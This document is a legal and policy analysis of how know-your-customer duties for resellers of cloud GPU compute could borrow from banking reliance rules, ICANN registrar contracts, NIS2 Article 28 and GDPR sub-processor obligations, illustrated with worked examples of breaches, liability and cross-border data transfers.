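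A chain of banks can also hide who is using an account. The regulation addresses one form of this by requiring banks to take steps to avoid respondents known to let shell banks use their accounts. A cloud provider could similarly take steps to avoid resellers that sell to other resellers without checking them.

### ICANN's contracts with registrars

Unlike banking, which relies on supervisors, domain registration relies on contracts. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a California non-profit, coordinates the system. A registry runs the database for an ending such as .com, and accredited registrars sell names with that ending to the public, often through resellers. The person or company that registers a name is called the registrant.

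ICANN's *2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement* defines a reseller as a company that helps distribute a registrar's domain registrations under an agreement with the registrar, or that provides some of the registrar's services with the registrar's actual knowledge. The reseller may collect the registrant's details, pass them to the registrar and help arrange the agreement between the two. The registrar must keep the registrant's name and contact details in its own database.

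A domain registrar has a contract with the final customer and a record of that customer's identity, even when a reseller made the sale. In compute resale, the cloud provider may have neither. A law could require both, but a compute reseller would then have to give its supplier the customer list it wants to protect.

ICANN's *Registrar Accreditation Agreement* (April 2023 version) makes the registrar responsible for the services it provides, whether it performs them itself or uses a reseller. The registrar must have a written agreement with every reseller that enables the registrar to meet all its own obligations. If the registrar learns that a reseller is putting it in breach, it must take reasonable steps to enforce that agreement. A registrar can be in breach even after an honest effort to control a reseller, because its responsibility for the service does not depend on effort.

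The agreement specifies few duties for resellers. Openprovider, a registrar, passes on several in its *Obligations for resellers*: a reseller must name the registrar when a customer asks, link to a statement of registrants' rights and not claim ICANN accreditation. These duties mostly inform customers and do not require the reseller to check who they are. A registrar that wants a reseller to verify registrants has to require this in its own contract with the reseller.

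A registrar's check is also much weaker than a bank's. Within 15 days of a registration, the registrar must check that the contact details are in a valid format and get a response from the registrant by email or telephone. A person who gives a false name and a working email address can pass this check. If someone later reports that the details are wrong, the registrar must take reasonable steps to investigate. The registrant must update changed details within seven days, and can lose the domain for deliberately giving false details or for ignoring the registrar's questions about them for more than 15 days.

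Price explains some of the difference. A domain name often sells for $10 to $20 a year, less than the $39 the Commerce Department estimated it would cost to check one new cloud customer. The 90-day GPU rental in the running example costs $43.2 million at $2 per GPU-hour, so the parties could afford a thorough check.

ICANN oversees registrars through annual certificates and audits. A senior officer must certify the registrar's compliance within 20 days of the end of each calendar year. ICANN can audit a registrar up to twice a year, demand documents and, with at least ten days' notice, visit its offices. ICANN's agreement with registrars gives it no matching right to inspect a reseller, so the registrar has to obtain any records the reseller holds.

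The agreement also makes it harder for a registrar to escape punishment by moving to a sister company. If ICANN terminates one registrar for misconduct that seriously harmed consumers or the public, and a second registrar in the group continues the same conduct, the other registrars in the group can be in breach too. ICANN must first give them written notice and 15 days to fix the problem. A compute law could use a similar provision against owners who open a new reseller each time a supplier closes an account.

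Some registrants hold a domain name for someone else to use, as proxy services do to keep their customers' details out of public records. A compute reseller is in a similar position when it rents GPUs in its own name for a developer to use. Under ICANN's agreement, the registrant must accept liability for harm caused by wrongful use of the domain name unless it identifies the user within seven days to anyone with reasonable evidence of that harm. This gives an intermediary a reason to identify the user without requiring it to disclose its whole customer list.

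That incentive would be weaker in computing. A company with a trademark claim will look for whoever is using a domain name, but an unlawful training run may have no obvious victim to bring a claim. The government would therefore need the right to ask who the customer is. Even then, a reseller with few assets might accept the liability rather than lose a large customer.

ICANN and the registrars have not always passed new duties down by contract. Since April 2024, registrars have had to act promptly to stop or disrupt the use of domain names for abuses such as phishing. According to ICANN's *2024 Global Amendments to the 2013 Registrar Accreditation Agreement (RAA)*, the parties agreed from the start that the changes would not "impose pass-through requirements" on registries or registrars. A registrar can meet this duty itself by suspending a name. A cloud provider can likewise cut off a harmful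 user on its own, but it still needs the reseller's help to identify that user.

### Article 28 of the NIS2 directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022), known as NIS2, places duties directly on companies throughout the domain-name chain. It is a cybersecurity law that each EU country must write into its own legislation. According to *The Impact of NIS2 on Ireland’s Domain Name Industry*, by the Irish registry .IE, it covers registrars and resellers of any size. A company outside the EU that offers these services within it must appoint a representative there.

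*Article 28, Database of domain name registration data* requires registries and companies providing registration services to have and publish procedures, including verification procedures, to ensure that their databases are accurate and complete. They must also answer lawful and justified requests for registrants' data within 72 hours.

The directive does not define "verification procedures". The DNS Research Federation points to recital 111, in the directive's introduction, which gives checks at registration and checks afterwards as examples. A registrar could therefore verify customers before activating their names, or activate the names first and investigate doubtful ones later. The same choice would have larger consequences in computing, because a developer could complete much of a training run before anyone verified its identity.

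Article 28 also does not specify which company must verify the registrant. SIDN, the Dutch registry, complained in *Uniform implementation of NIS2 article 28 remains a long way off* that Article 28 leaves national governments to work out who verifies, what they verify and how. If a registry, a registrar and a reseller all have the duty, each may assume that another has done the work. A registrar that sells in several countries may also find that those countries divide the work differently.

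The article requires the companies to cooperate so that they do not collect the same data twice. Lawyers and industry groups have disagreed about whether it also lets one company keep the database for all of them. CircleID's *Alternative Insights on Article 28 of the NIS2 Directive* (2024) argues that it does not, because earlier wording covered duplication in both collecting and maintaining the data, while the final text mentions only collecting. On this view, a registrar can collect the registrant's details once but must pass them to the registry, and both companies must keep their own databases.

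The change in wording makes this the stronger reading. It also means that registries receive customer data from registrars, the kind of transfer compute resellers oppose.

Companies have started to use contracts to divide the work. Germany's law implementing NIS2 took effect on 6 December 2025, and eco, an internet industry association, has published a template that registries and registrars can adapt. The template builds on ICANN's standard agreement between registries and registrars, according to CircleID's *NIS2*. Each company keeps its own legal duty regardless of which one does the checking.

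### What compute resellers would need

The older arrangements differ in how much the company further up the chain learns about the customer, and in how much responsibility it bears:

| Arrangement | Does the company further up learn the customer's name? | Who oversees the intermediary's checks? | Who is responsible if a check fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance in finance | Yes | The intermediary's supervisor | The relying institution, unless the US release applies |
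| Outsourcing in finance | Yes | The institution that hired the contractor | The institution that hired the contractor |
| Correspondent banking | Not as a rule, but it must be able to for payable-through accounts | The respondent's supervisor | The respondent for its customers, the correspondent for its assessment of the respondent |
| Domain resale | Yes | The registrar | The registrar |
| Foreign compute resale under the 2024 US draft | Usually not | The cloud provider | Usually the cloud provider |

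The 2024 draft would have made cloud providers responsible for customer checks without giving them the customers' names or a supervised intermediary. None of the older arrangements does this. A company responsible for the checks normally gets the names, and a correspondent bank that does not get them can rely on another country's supervisor.

Compute resellers generally lack that supervision. Suppose the reseller in the running example is a telephone company in Singapore. It has a telecommunications regulator, but that regulator does not inspect how the company identifies GPU customers, so the company would fail FATF's test. A contract with the cloud provider can require audits, but the auditor cannot fine the reseller or withdraw its licence.

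Cloud providers could set up an accreditation scheme like ICANN's. ICANN has influence over registrars because it ordinarily requires registries to use accredited ones, so a registrar that loses its accreditation can no longer get domain names directly from them. By contrast, a compute reseller that fails one cloud provider's audit can buy from another. Accreditation would therefore work only if most large providers took part or a government made it compulsory. It would also have to cover resellers directly, whereas ICANN leaves registrars to oversee theirs.

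A common standard is easier to create. The EU regulation lists the details that institutions must collect, explains how to calculate indirect ownership by multiplying the shares at each level of a chain, and has separate rules for people who control a company in other ways. Two banks looking at the same customer should therefore reach the same answer, but compute resellers have no equivalent list of details to collect.

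A cloud provider could write its own standard for customer checks into its contracts, much as an American bank can have another institution carry out parts of its identification program. But a reseller that buys from four cloud providers might have to check the same developer in four different ways. An industry standard would avoid this if it covered the parent company and the purpose of the computing as well as the individual owners.

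Contracts can also give the cloud provider access to the reseller's customer records, but the deadline for handing them over needs to be short. If the cloud provider has doubts about a developer and waits five working days for the developer's file, the developer can use about 1.7 million GPU-hours in that week, or 8 percent of the rental. A 30-day wait would allow 7.2 million. The cloud provider could reduce this risk by obtaining the file before the rental starts, or by keeping the right to suspend service while it waits. Where local privacy or secrecy law prevents the reseller from sending the file abroad, a contractual promise to send it may be of little use.

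FATF and the EU let an institution rely on someone else's check of a customer's identity, owners and purpose, but they leave ongoing monitoring to the institution that runs the account. This division would suit computing fairly well, because the reseller meets the customer and the cloud provider can measure how the customer uses the chips. However, the cloud provider must know what the customer told the reseller to notice that someone who rented GPUs to run a finished model has started training a new one.

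## Sub-processors under EU data-protection law

Computing companies already pass one kind of legal duty along a chain of contracts. When a business stores personal data with a cloud provider, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the business to choose a provider that will protect the data. If the provider sub-contracts the work, it must require the same protections from the sub-contractor.

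Under the GDPR, a controller decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on the controller's behalf, and a sub-processor is another party that the processor engages. If the AI developer in the running example trained its model on personal data, it would be a controller and would have to know which companies were handling the data for it. In customer verification, by contrast, the suppliers have to identify the developer.

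For example, a Dutch insurer might rent GPUs from an Irish cloud provider to train a model on its customers' medical claims. The provider runs the job at a data centre in Poland, where another company manages the servers and storage. The insurer is the controller, the cloud provider is its processor and the company managing the servers and storage is a sub-processor.

The main rules are in Article 28 of the GDPR. The fullest guide to applying them in long chains of processors is *Opinion 22/2024 on certain obligations following from the reliance on processor(s)* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data-protection authorities. The EDPB considers that the sub-processor rules apply when a processor entrusts another company with work that requires processing personal data, so a landlord that supplied only a building and power would probably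 fall outside them.

### The steps in Article 28

The insurer may use only processors that give "sufficient guarantees" that they will protect the data as the GDPR requires. An approved certificate or code of conduct counts as evidence but is not conclusive.

The insurer and the provider must then sign a written contract that describes the data, the purpose and the duration, and lets the provider use the data only on the insurer's documented instructions. The provider must also keep the data secure, accept audits, help the insurer answer customers who ask to see their data, and delete or return the data at the end. If the provider used the claims to train its own model, it would count as a controller for that use and take on a controller's duties.

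The provider needs the insurer's written authorisation before it brings in the operator. A specific authorisation covers a named company and a particular task, and the EDPB treats a request as refused if the insurer does not answer in time. A general authorisation lets the provider change its sub-processors later, as long as it tells the insurer about each intended change in time for the insurer to object. The provider has to draw the insurer's attention to the change, so just editing a list on a website would not be enough.

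Article 28 sets no notice period and does not specify what happens after an objection. The provider might offer another data centre. But if the provider uses the same operator for all its customers, the insurer's only practical option may be to leave. The right to object is of little use to a customer that cannot move its data before the change takes effect.

The provider's contract with the operator must impose "the same data protection obligations" as the insurer's contract with the provider. The EDPB interprets this to mean the same in substance, so the wording can differ. If the insurer's contract requires encryption and deletion within 30 days, the provider's contract with the operator cannot allow unencrypted storage for 90 days. If the operator hires its own processor, it must pass the obligations on again. US health-data rules use a similar chain of contracts.

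If the operator fails to meet its obligations, the provider is fully liable to the insurer, even if the provider chose a reputable operator and signed the right contract. The insurer also remains responsible to the authorities and to its customers.

### Which companies the controller must know

In July 2024 the Danish data-protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board whether a controller must identify every processor in the chain or only the first line of sub-processors. The Board answered in October that controllers should have the identities of all of them "readily available at all times", however low the risk. National authorities are supposed to follow the Board's opinion, though it does not bind companies directly.

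The Board uses "identity" to mean each company's name and address, a contact person and a description of what the company does with the data. HSF Kramer's *EDPB Opinion: How far down the supply chain do controller duties extend* presents the description as part of the requirement, so a list of names would not be enough. The first processor should supply the information without waiting for a request, and keep it up to date.

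The Board acknowledged that the GDPR does not expressly require this, but derived the duty from others that a controller could not perform without the names. In January 2023, for example, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *RW v Österreichische Post* that people who ask who has received their data are normally entitled to know the recipients' actual identities. The insurer must also tell recipients when it corrects or erases data. After a breach or a bankruptcy, it may have to contact the operator without going through the cloud provider.

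The court made an exception for cases where the controller cannot identify the recipients. A controller could exploit that exception by never asking for their names, so the Board had good reason to prevent this.

The work can grow quickly. If the insurer has one provider with five sub-processors, and each of those has four more, it must keep track of 26 companies, any of which may change its suppliers. Controllers had also objected that they have little control over which sub-processors a provider engages. The Board knew of this difficulty from a report on public bodies' use of cloud services, which came out of a joint enforcement exercise in 2022. It replied that practical difficulties do not release controllers from their responsibilities.

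This is hard on a small company that has to accept a large provider's standard terms. But the provider needs to know its own suppliers anyway, and one well-kept list can serve thousands of customers. The Board's position is therefore easier to defend on listing suppliers' names than on checking every company in detail.

### How much checking is enough

In the EDPB's view, the insurer, as controller, must verify the guarantees of every processor in the chain, whatever the level of risk. It has less to check when the data are low-risk, because they need less elaborate protection.

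The Board does not prescribe a method. A controller can send a questionnaire, ask for policies and audit reports, review certificates and public information, or inspect the site. For a list of newsletter subscribers, a certificate and a short description of each sub-processor might be enough. The insurer's medical claims are much more sensitive, so it might want an independent audit of the Polish operator. It could also require the cloud provider to examine the operator more closely and document the results. The insurer has to repeat the checks at suitable intervals.

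The insurer may rely on what the provider tells it about the operator, but it must follow up if the information is incomplete or inaccurate, or raises questions. For example, it must follow up if the provider sends a security certificate for a site in Warsaw but the servers are in Gdańsk.

The provider should propose only sub-processors that offer sufficient guarantees, but the insurer makes the final decision and must be able to show the authority why it found those guarantees sufficient. If the insurer gives a general authorisation, it should set criteria for the provider's choices, such as expertise, reliability and resources.

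Some companies sign a data-processing agreement and then treat their obligations as met. Mondaq's *Developments in data protection law: new EDPB guidelines and opinions* concludes that the European Data Protection Board clearly rejects this practice, and that controllers will have to carry out periodic reviews. These reviews could duplicate work, because a provider with 10,000 business customers could receive 10,000 questionnaires about the same data centre. Sharing an audit report would be cheaper, and under the Board's approach controllers may use reports from trustworthy third parties. A shared report would still have to cover the services and locations that each controller uses.

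### When to read the sub-processing contracts

The Board was more lenient about paperwork. It concluded that controllers have no duty to ask routinely for every sub-processing contract. The insurer should ask for the operator's contract if:

- it doubts that the provider or the operator is complying with Article 28;
- the operator has had a data breach;
- it learns, for example, that the operator's standard contract lacks terms the GDPR requires;
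- the data-protection authority asks for the contract.

Controllers should also have a process for checking a sample of sub-processor contracts. An insurer with twenty sub-processors might read four of the contracts each year, starting with those of the companies that hold medical records. The provider must hand over a contract on request, and the insurer is no less responsible if it chooses not to check.

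This guidance is not entirely consistent. The Board also observed that a controller may be unable to judge a sub-processor's guarantees without reading the contract. For sensitive data, the controller might therefore have to read it even when nothing has gone wrong. The contract is also only part of the evidence, because the parties may not do what it says.

### Data that leave the European Economic Area

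The GDPR restricts transfers of personal data outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Remote access can count as a transfer, for example if the Polish operator hires an Indian company to maintain its storage and that company's engineers can read the claims from India. The insurer decides whether to allow such transfers and remains responsible for them even when a sub-processor sends the data.

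Before the Indian company starts work, the insurer should have a record of which data will go where and why, including any remote access. The operator prepares this record because it sends the data. The insurer's other checks depend on the legal basis for the transfer.

If the European Commission has issued an adequacy decision, which recognises that a country protects personal data well enough, the insurer checks that the decision is still in force and covers the data in question. It does not have to examine that country's rules on sending data elsewhere, because the Commission has already done so, but it must still be satisfied with the sub-processor's guarantees.

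Without an adequacy decision, the companies can use safeguards such as standard contractual clauses. The operator must assess whether local law, especially on government access to data, would prevent the Indian company from keeping its promises. If it would, the operator must add protections or not send the data. The insurer can rely on the operator's assessment but must question it if it is weak.

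If the Indian company then passes the data to a contractor in a third country, it makes an onward transfer. Under the European Union's standard clauses for international transfers, it may do this only on the insurer's documented instructions. The contractor must normally accept the same clauses, offer other approved safeguards or be in a country with a suitable adequacy decision. The EDPB expects the insurer to have documents showing that the Indian company follows these rules.

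The Danish authority also asked about contracts that let a processor depart from its instructions when a "law or binding order of a governmental body" requires it. The GDPR's exception covers only the law of the EU and its member states. The Board concluded that the broader wording does not in itself break Article 28, but that it neither releases the processor from the GDPR nor turns a foreign government's order into an instruction from the controller. A cloud provider that obeys a foreign order to hand over the claims data could therefore break European law.

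### How the standard clauses carry the duties onward

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/915* (2021) contains standard clauses, a ready-made contract that meets the requirements of Article 28. The insurer and the cloud provider can write their own contract instead. If they use the standard clauses, they may add only terms that do not contradict them.

Clause 7.7 covers sub-processors. The parties choose specific or general authorisation and fill in the notice period. The provider must sign a contract with the operator that contains the same obligations in substance, and must ensure that the operator complies. The provider must give the insurer a copy of the contract on request, though it may black out business secrets such as prices. It must also tell the insurer whenever the operator fails to meet its contractual obligations.

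The insurer has no contract with the operator, which becomes a serious problem if the cloud provider fails. The standard clauses therefore require the provider to include a third-party-beneficiary clause in its contract with the operator. This gives the insurer enforceable rights under that contract even though it did not sign it. If the provider has disappeared, ceased to exist or become insolvent, the insurer can end the operator's contract and tell the operator to erase or return the data.

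This right helps the insurer recover its customers' records, but it does not let the insurer order the operator to finish training the model. It also does not apply when the provider is still in business and refuses to cooperate. The insurer can use it only if the provider put the clause in the operator's contract before the collapse.

An optional "docking clause" allows the operator to join the contract between the insurer and the provider as a processor, if everyone agrees. The insurer would then have a direct contract with the operator even while the provider was still in business. A large operator might refuse, since it would have to deal separately with every customer of every cloud company it serves.

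If the provider itself breaks the clauses, the insurer may suspend the processing. The insurer may end the contract if the provider does not resume compliance within a reasonable time, and in any case within a month.

The European Union's transfer clauses give controllers more direct contact with distant sub-processors. When one processor sends data to another outside the EU, the receiving company needs the controller's own authorisation before it sub-contracts. It must also report a breach to the company that sent the data and, where appropriate and feasible, to the controller.

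### A breach at the Polish data centre

Suppose the Polish operator leaves the factory password on an internet-connected storage system, and an attacker copies the medical claims of 10,000 customers. The operator discovers the theft at 09:00 on Monday and tells the cloud provider at 15:00 on Tuesday. The provider tells the insurer at 10:00 on Wednesday.

The GDPR requires processors to report a breach "without undue delay" but sets no number of hours. An authority might accept the operator's 30 hours and the provider's 19, or might decide that one of them waited too long. The insurer must notify the Dutch authority, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of the breach. That deadline is 10:00 on Saturday, 121 hours after the operator's discovery. The insurer can send what it knows first and add details later. Stolen medical records are likely to put customers at high risk, so the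 insurer must also tell them without undue delay.

Suppose each customer loses €300, or €3 million in total. The insurer is liable unless it proves that it was not in any way responsible. This will be difficult, because the Court of Justice ruled in December 2023 and January 2024 that the controller must prove its security was appropriate. The provider and the operator are liable to customers only if they broke duties that the GDPR places on processors, or ignored the insurer's lawful instructions. The operator clearly failed to keep the data secure.

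A court might find that all three companies contributed. The insurer never checked the operator's security, and the provider ignored an audit that had warned about factory passwords. The customers can then claim the full €3 million from any one of the companies, but can collect it only once. If the insurer pays and the court assigns 10 percent of the responsibility to the insurer, 20 percent to the provider and 70 percent to the operator, the insurer can recover €600,000 from the provider and €2.1 million from the operator, and bears the remaining €300,000.

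If the operator is insolvent, the insurer can also claim the operator's €2.1 million from the provider, because Article 28 makes the provider fully liable to the controller for its sub-processor's failures. The provider would then bear €2.7 million and have a claim against the insolvent operator. The insurer could claim against the provider even if the provider had done nothing wrong itself, but the customers could not.

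| Who brings the claim | Against the insurer | Against the cloud provider | Against the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Full loss, unless the insurer was in no way responsible | Full loss, if the provider broke its own duties or instructions | Full loss, if the operator broke its own duties or instructions |
| Insurer | – | The provider's share, and the operator's failures | The operator's share of compensation the insurer has paid |
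| Cloud provider | The insurer's share of compensation the provider has paid | – | Breach of the sub-processing contract |
| Data-protection authority | Fine for the insurer's own violations | Fine for the provider's own violations | Fine for the operator's own violations |

Commercial contracts often limit what a provider has to pay. A limit in the insurer's contract cannot reduce the customers' claims, because the customers did not sign it. It is less clear whether the limit can restrict the provider's liability to the insurer, since Article 28 calls for full liability and does not mention limits. If a €1 million limit were valid and covered all the insurer's claims, the insurer would have to bear another €1.7 million.

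Fines are separate from compensation. For violations of the rules on processors, security and breach reports, the maximum fine is €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum would therefore be €40 million for a cloud provider with a turnover of €2 billion and €10 million for an operator with a turnover of €100 million. The authority can fine one company or several, but each only for its own violations.

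### Recent rulings and proposed changes

The Court of Justice's 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB* concerned pseudonymised data, in which codes replace names. Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) explains that the same records may be personal data for one organisation but not for an independent recipient with no realistic way to identify the people in them. The law firm groups a controller's processors with the controller, so the Polish operator probably could not avoid the GDPR by showing that it held only coded claims while the insurer kept the key.

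The EU is also considering amendments to the GDPR. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states had agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026. According to Lewis Silkin, controllers would have to report only breaches likely to result in a high risk to people, and would have 96 hours to do so. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* adds that each country would have a single national entry point for reports, instead of the EU-wide one the Commission proposed.

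These changes are not yet law. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported in October that negotiations would begin once the European Parliament had agreed its own position.

Under the Council's version, the insurer would still have to report the stolen medical claims, but it would have until 10:00 on Sunday. If the attacker had copied only strongly encrypted records and not the key, the insurer might not have to report the theft. The extra day would not reduce the 49 hours it took for the news from Poland to reach the insurer. To shorten that delay, the companies could write a fixed deadline into each contract, such as 12 hours for the operator and 12 for the provider.

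## How training-run checks differ from data-protection duties

The GDPR passes legal duties through several contracts to the last company in the chain, so a cloud provider might want to reuse GDPR clauses for customer verification. But under the GDPR a customer checks its suppliers, while under a verification law a supplier checks its customers, and many of the other differences follow from this.

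| | Data protection under the GDPR | Customer verification in computing |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks whom | The customer checks its suppliers | The supplier checks its customers |
| Whom the duty protects | People whose data the companies handle | The public, or national security |
| Trigger | Personal data | The customer's identity, ownership or headquarters, or the amount of computing |
| What the checker must learn | Who handles the data, where and how safely | Who uses the computing and, in some schemes, what for |
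| Who can give permission | The controller approves sub-processors | A government grants a licence or exemption |
| What the state receives | Mainly breach reports | Annual certifications and training reports (2024 draft), licence applications and some monthly reports (2026 rule) |
| Records after the contract ends | The processor deletes or returns the data | The provider keeps the file for at least two years (2024 draft) |
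| What follows a failure | Compensation and fines | Fines, closed accounts, prison for wilful violations, loss of chip supplies |

### Incentives, triggers and permission

When a Dutch insurer asks its cloud provider for a list of sub-processors, the provider has a commercial reason to answer because the insurer is its paying customer. A reseller that asks a developer for ownership papers is the seller, and a strict check could lose it a $43.2 million sale. A developer that cannot legally rent the chips also gains a great deal by concealing its parent company, while a cloud provider seldom gains much by concealing which data centre it uses.

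The two duties often apply to different customers. A dentist who stores 200 patient files on a rented server comes under the GDPR but is of no interest to a regulator of AI training. A developer that spends 10^26 operations training a model on computer code and machine-generated proofs may hand over almost no personal data, yet it is the customer such a regulator most wants to identify. The type of data makes no difference under the 2026 export rule. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that Hong Kong counts as part of China under the rule's headquarters test.

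Under the GDPR, the insurer decides whether its provider may bring in another data centre, though it cannot waive its policyholders' rights. A verification law gives neither the customer nor the provider such a choice. Under the 2024 draft, only the Secretary of Commerce could grant an exemption, after consulting the defence, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs. Under the 2026 rule, the government likewise decides on licences. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the rule also requires a licence for chips going to the United Arab Emirates, unless the transaction involves only certain preapproved entities.

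Governments also learn more from verification than from data-protection duties. A data-protection authority can demand a controller's records, but it does not routinely receive a list of every company's processors. According to the National Law Review, the export rule's monthly reports on chips for American-headquartered companies in the five high-risk countries include the names of the parties, their ultimate parents and any additional end users, as well as the product, quantity and computing capacity.

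A verification law depends much more than a data-protection law on inspections and reports to uncover failures. People whose medical records leak can complain, sue and recover money once they are notified, but nobody gets such a notice when a reseller accepts a forged company register.

### Copying an Article 28 clause

Suppose the American cloud provider in the running example copies the sub-processor clause from a data-processing agreement into its contract with the reseller, replacing "personal data" with "computing capacity". This puts the reseller in the controller's position. The cloud provider must tell the reseller which data-centre operator it uses, give notice before changing operators, and impose the same obligations on the operator. If the reseller signs the same clause with the developer, it must pass all these names on to the developer.

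The developer gets a complete list of its suppliers. The cloud provider and the operator still do not know who the developer is, because the clause requires each company to disclose its suppliers but not its customers.

Reversing the clause would help by requiring the reseller to name its customers and make them name anyone to whom they sublet capacity. But a list of names is weaker evidence here than in data protection, because the end user may be lying. The clause would therefore also need a duty to check the names against company registers, payment records or other independent evidence.

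Three features of Article 28 can be reused in this reversed form. The first is a disclosed chain, which would let the cloud provider find the end user without questioning each intermediary in turn. The second is advance notice of changes. If the developer wanted to sublet 2,000 of its 10,000 GPUs, the cloud provider would hear about it before the new user logged in and could object. The third is retained liability. Under the GDPR, a processor answers to its customer for the suppliers it hires, whereas a compute reseller would answer to its supplier for the customers it brings in.

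Other parts of Article 28 do not carry over to training-run checks. A processor may use personal data only on its customer's instructions, but a customer under investigation must not be able to tell its supplier to stop checking. Deleting the data when the contract ends would destroy the file an investigator needs. The controller's power to approve sub-processors has no equivalent either, since a reseller cannot authorise a sale for which the law requires a government licence.

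### The reseller as controller or processor

The GDPR protects individuals, so a company's name, its place of incorporation and the number of GPUs it rents normally fall outside it. But a verification file also contains a good deal of personal data, such as the owners' addresses and, under the 2024 draft, the time and IP address of every login. If 40 of the developer's engineers each logged in once a day for 90 days, the file would hold 3,600 access records, many of them traceable to a particular engineer.

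Suppose the reseller is Belgian, the cloud provider American and the developer Brazilian. The GDPR applies to the reseller's file because the reseller is established in the European Union, even if the developer's owners are not European.

Whether the reseller is a controller roughly follows the distinction between reliance and outsourcing. A reseller that checks the developer under its own duty, or to protect its own business, is a controller. If it only collects documents in the cloud provider's name and under its procedure, and has no use of its own for them, it is probably the provider's processor for that task.

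The 2024 draft falls between these cases, though closer to the first. It would have made the American provider require a verification program, but the Belgian reseller would have written the program, chosen how to verify customers and kept the files, so the reseller looks like a controller. If the provider imposed its own form and regularly used the answers, a data-protection authority might treat the two companies as joint controllers, who must agree which of them performs each GDPR duty. No European authority appears to have decided the question for compute resellers, and the roles named in the contract would not settle it.

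The same reseller may be the controller of the developer's identity file and, if it also manages the storage, the processor of any personal data the developer trains on. A contract that calls the reseller "the processor" throughout would then misstate its role for the identity file.

As a controller, the reseller must tell the developer's owners that it holds their details and who will receive them, normally within a month if the developer supplied them. It must give the owners a copy of their details on request and delete the details when it no longer needs them. Under the 2024 draft's two-year minimum, it would have to keep the earliest records of a 90-day rental for about 27 months, and it would need a reason under European law to do so.

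The draft contained some protections that a European authority would recognise. Providers would have had to protect the records with encryption or other methods and give access only to employees who needed them. They would also have needed a way to help legitimate customers who failed verification or had their identities stolen. The legal difficulty has more to do with the reason for collecting the records than with their security.

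### A legal basis for the file

Article 6 of the GDPR lists the permitted reasons for using personal data. European banks can rely on a legal obligation, because EU anti-money-laundering law requires their checks. The NIS2 directive gives domain registrars a similar basis. Neither an American rule nor a promise to an American supplier counts as a legal obligation under Article 6, because the obligation must come from EU or member-state law.

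The reseller could ask the developer's owners for consent, but they can withdraw it at any time. The legal basis for performing a contract also fits badly, because the owners are not personally parties to the rental. This leaves legitimate interests as the basis. According to the National Law Review, the EDPB's guidelines set three conditions for relying on it. The reseller must pursue a real and lawful interest, the use of the data must be necessary for that interest, and the rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

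The reseller can fairly argue that a company renting out $43.2 million of computing has its own reasons to identify the customer, including the risks of fraud, unpaid bills, breaching European sanctions and losing its supplier.

But under the European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025), a private company cannot rely on legitimate interests to collect and store personal data preventively for law-enforcement authorities to request, if this is unrelated to its own commercial activities. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave almost exactly this reason for its two-year retention period, saying that investigators might need the records if they came to suspect an account.

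The reseller should therefore be able to justify records that serve its own business, such as the owners' names and proof of who placed the order. It would have more trouble justifying 27 months of login records kept only in case an American investigator asked for them. Records kept to retain an American supplier's approval fall between these cases, because it is unsettled whether retaining that approval is a commercial purpose in its own right or a way of bringing a foreign government's demand under European law. A European verification law would remove most of the doubt by giving the reseller a legal obligation.

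Companies had raised the conflict before the draft appeared. When the Department of Commerce asked in 2021 how its rules should deal with the GDPR and California's privacy law, some commenters wanted an assurance that processing customers' data would comply with both. Others asked the department not to disrupt negotiations over data flows between the United States and other countries. Many wanted help for American investigators seeking domain-registration data, which had become harder to obtain since the GDPR.

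Commerce replied that it had tried to make the draft consistent with international obligations, because the information was either unprotected or covered by exemptions, which it did not name. The GDPR protects a beneficial owner's home address, and its allowances for public security and law enforcement generally depend on EU or national law. The reply is plausible for purely corporate information but weak for the rest of the file.

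The 2026 export rule conflicts less with data-protection duties, because a customer's headquarters and corporate parent are facts about companies. A Belgian data centre could tell a chip supplier that none of its large customers has a parent in a restricted country without naming an individual. The rule also covers whether people in those countries own or control a customer, which can involve personal data. The data centre could reduce this problem by sending only its conclusion and keeping the passport copies, if the American authorities accepted that.

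### Sending the file to an American provider

To send the file to the American cloud provider, the Belgian reseller needs both a legal basis under Article 6 and a separate ground for transferring personal data outside the European Economic Area. The European Commission's 2023 adequacy decision for the United States covers only companies certified under the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. If the provider isn't certified, the reseller could use standard contractual clauses, but it would have to assess American law, including any rule requiring the provider to report customers to the Commerce Department.

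Under the 2024 draft, Commerce would have obtained information about the reseller's customers from the American provider, not the reseller. This affects which European rules apply. Article 48 of the GDPR covers demands that foreign courts and authorities send to companies in the EU. According to the European Data Protection Board, it does not apply when an authority asks a parent company in its own country for data and the parent then asks its European subsidiary. The subsidiary's disclosure is still a transfer, however, and needs both a legal basis and a transfer ground.

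The Board did not discuss a cloud provider and an independent reseller, but the same reasoning should apply to them. Sending the demand through the American provider would therefore avoid Article 48 but would not give the reseller permission to hand over the file.

### A direct demand from a foreign authority

Suppose instead that Commerce orders the Belgian reseller in writing to identify the developer's owners. Under Article 48, a European court or authority can recognise or enforce the order only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a treaty on mutual legal assistance. The rule covers official requests from any kind of foreign authority, including financial regulators and national security agencies, so it would also cover an export-control agency. It applies whether or not the authority threatens a penalty.

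An agreement that allows American authorities to make binding requests directly to European companies can supply the legal basis, and also the transfer ground if it contains adequate safeguards. Most mutual assistance treaties work between governments. Where only such a treaty applies, the Board advises that the reseller should generally refer Commerce to the Belgian authorities. This protects the owners' rights but is slow, and a 90-day training run could end before the answer arrives.

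The order itself is neither a legal basis nor a transfer ground, but Article 48 does not stop the reseller from looking for both elsewhere in the GDPR. Inside Global Tech reports that the Board mentioned the Second Additional Protocol to the Convention on Cybercrime as possible support for disclosure in the public interest. The protocol is about criminal investigations, so it would be more useful for tracing a hacker than for routine reports on lawful training.

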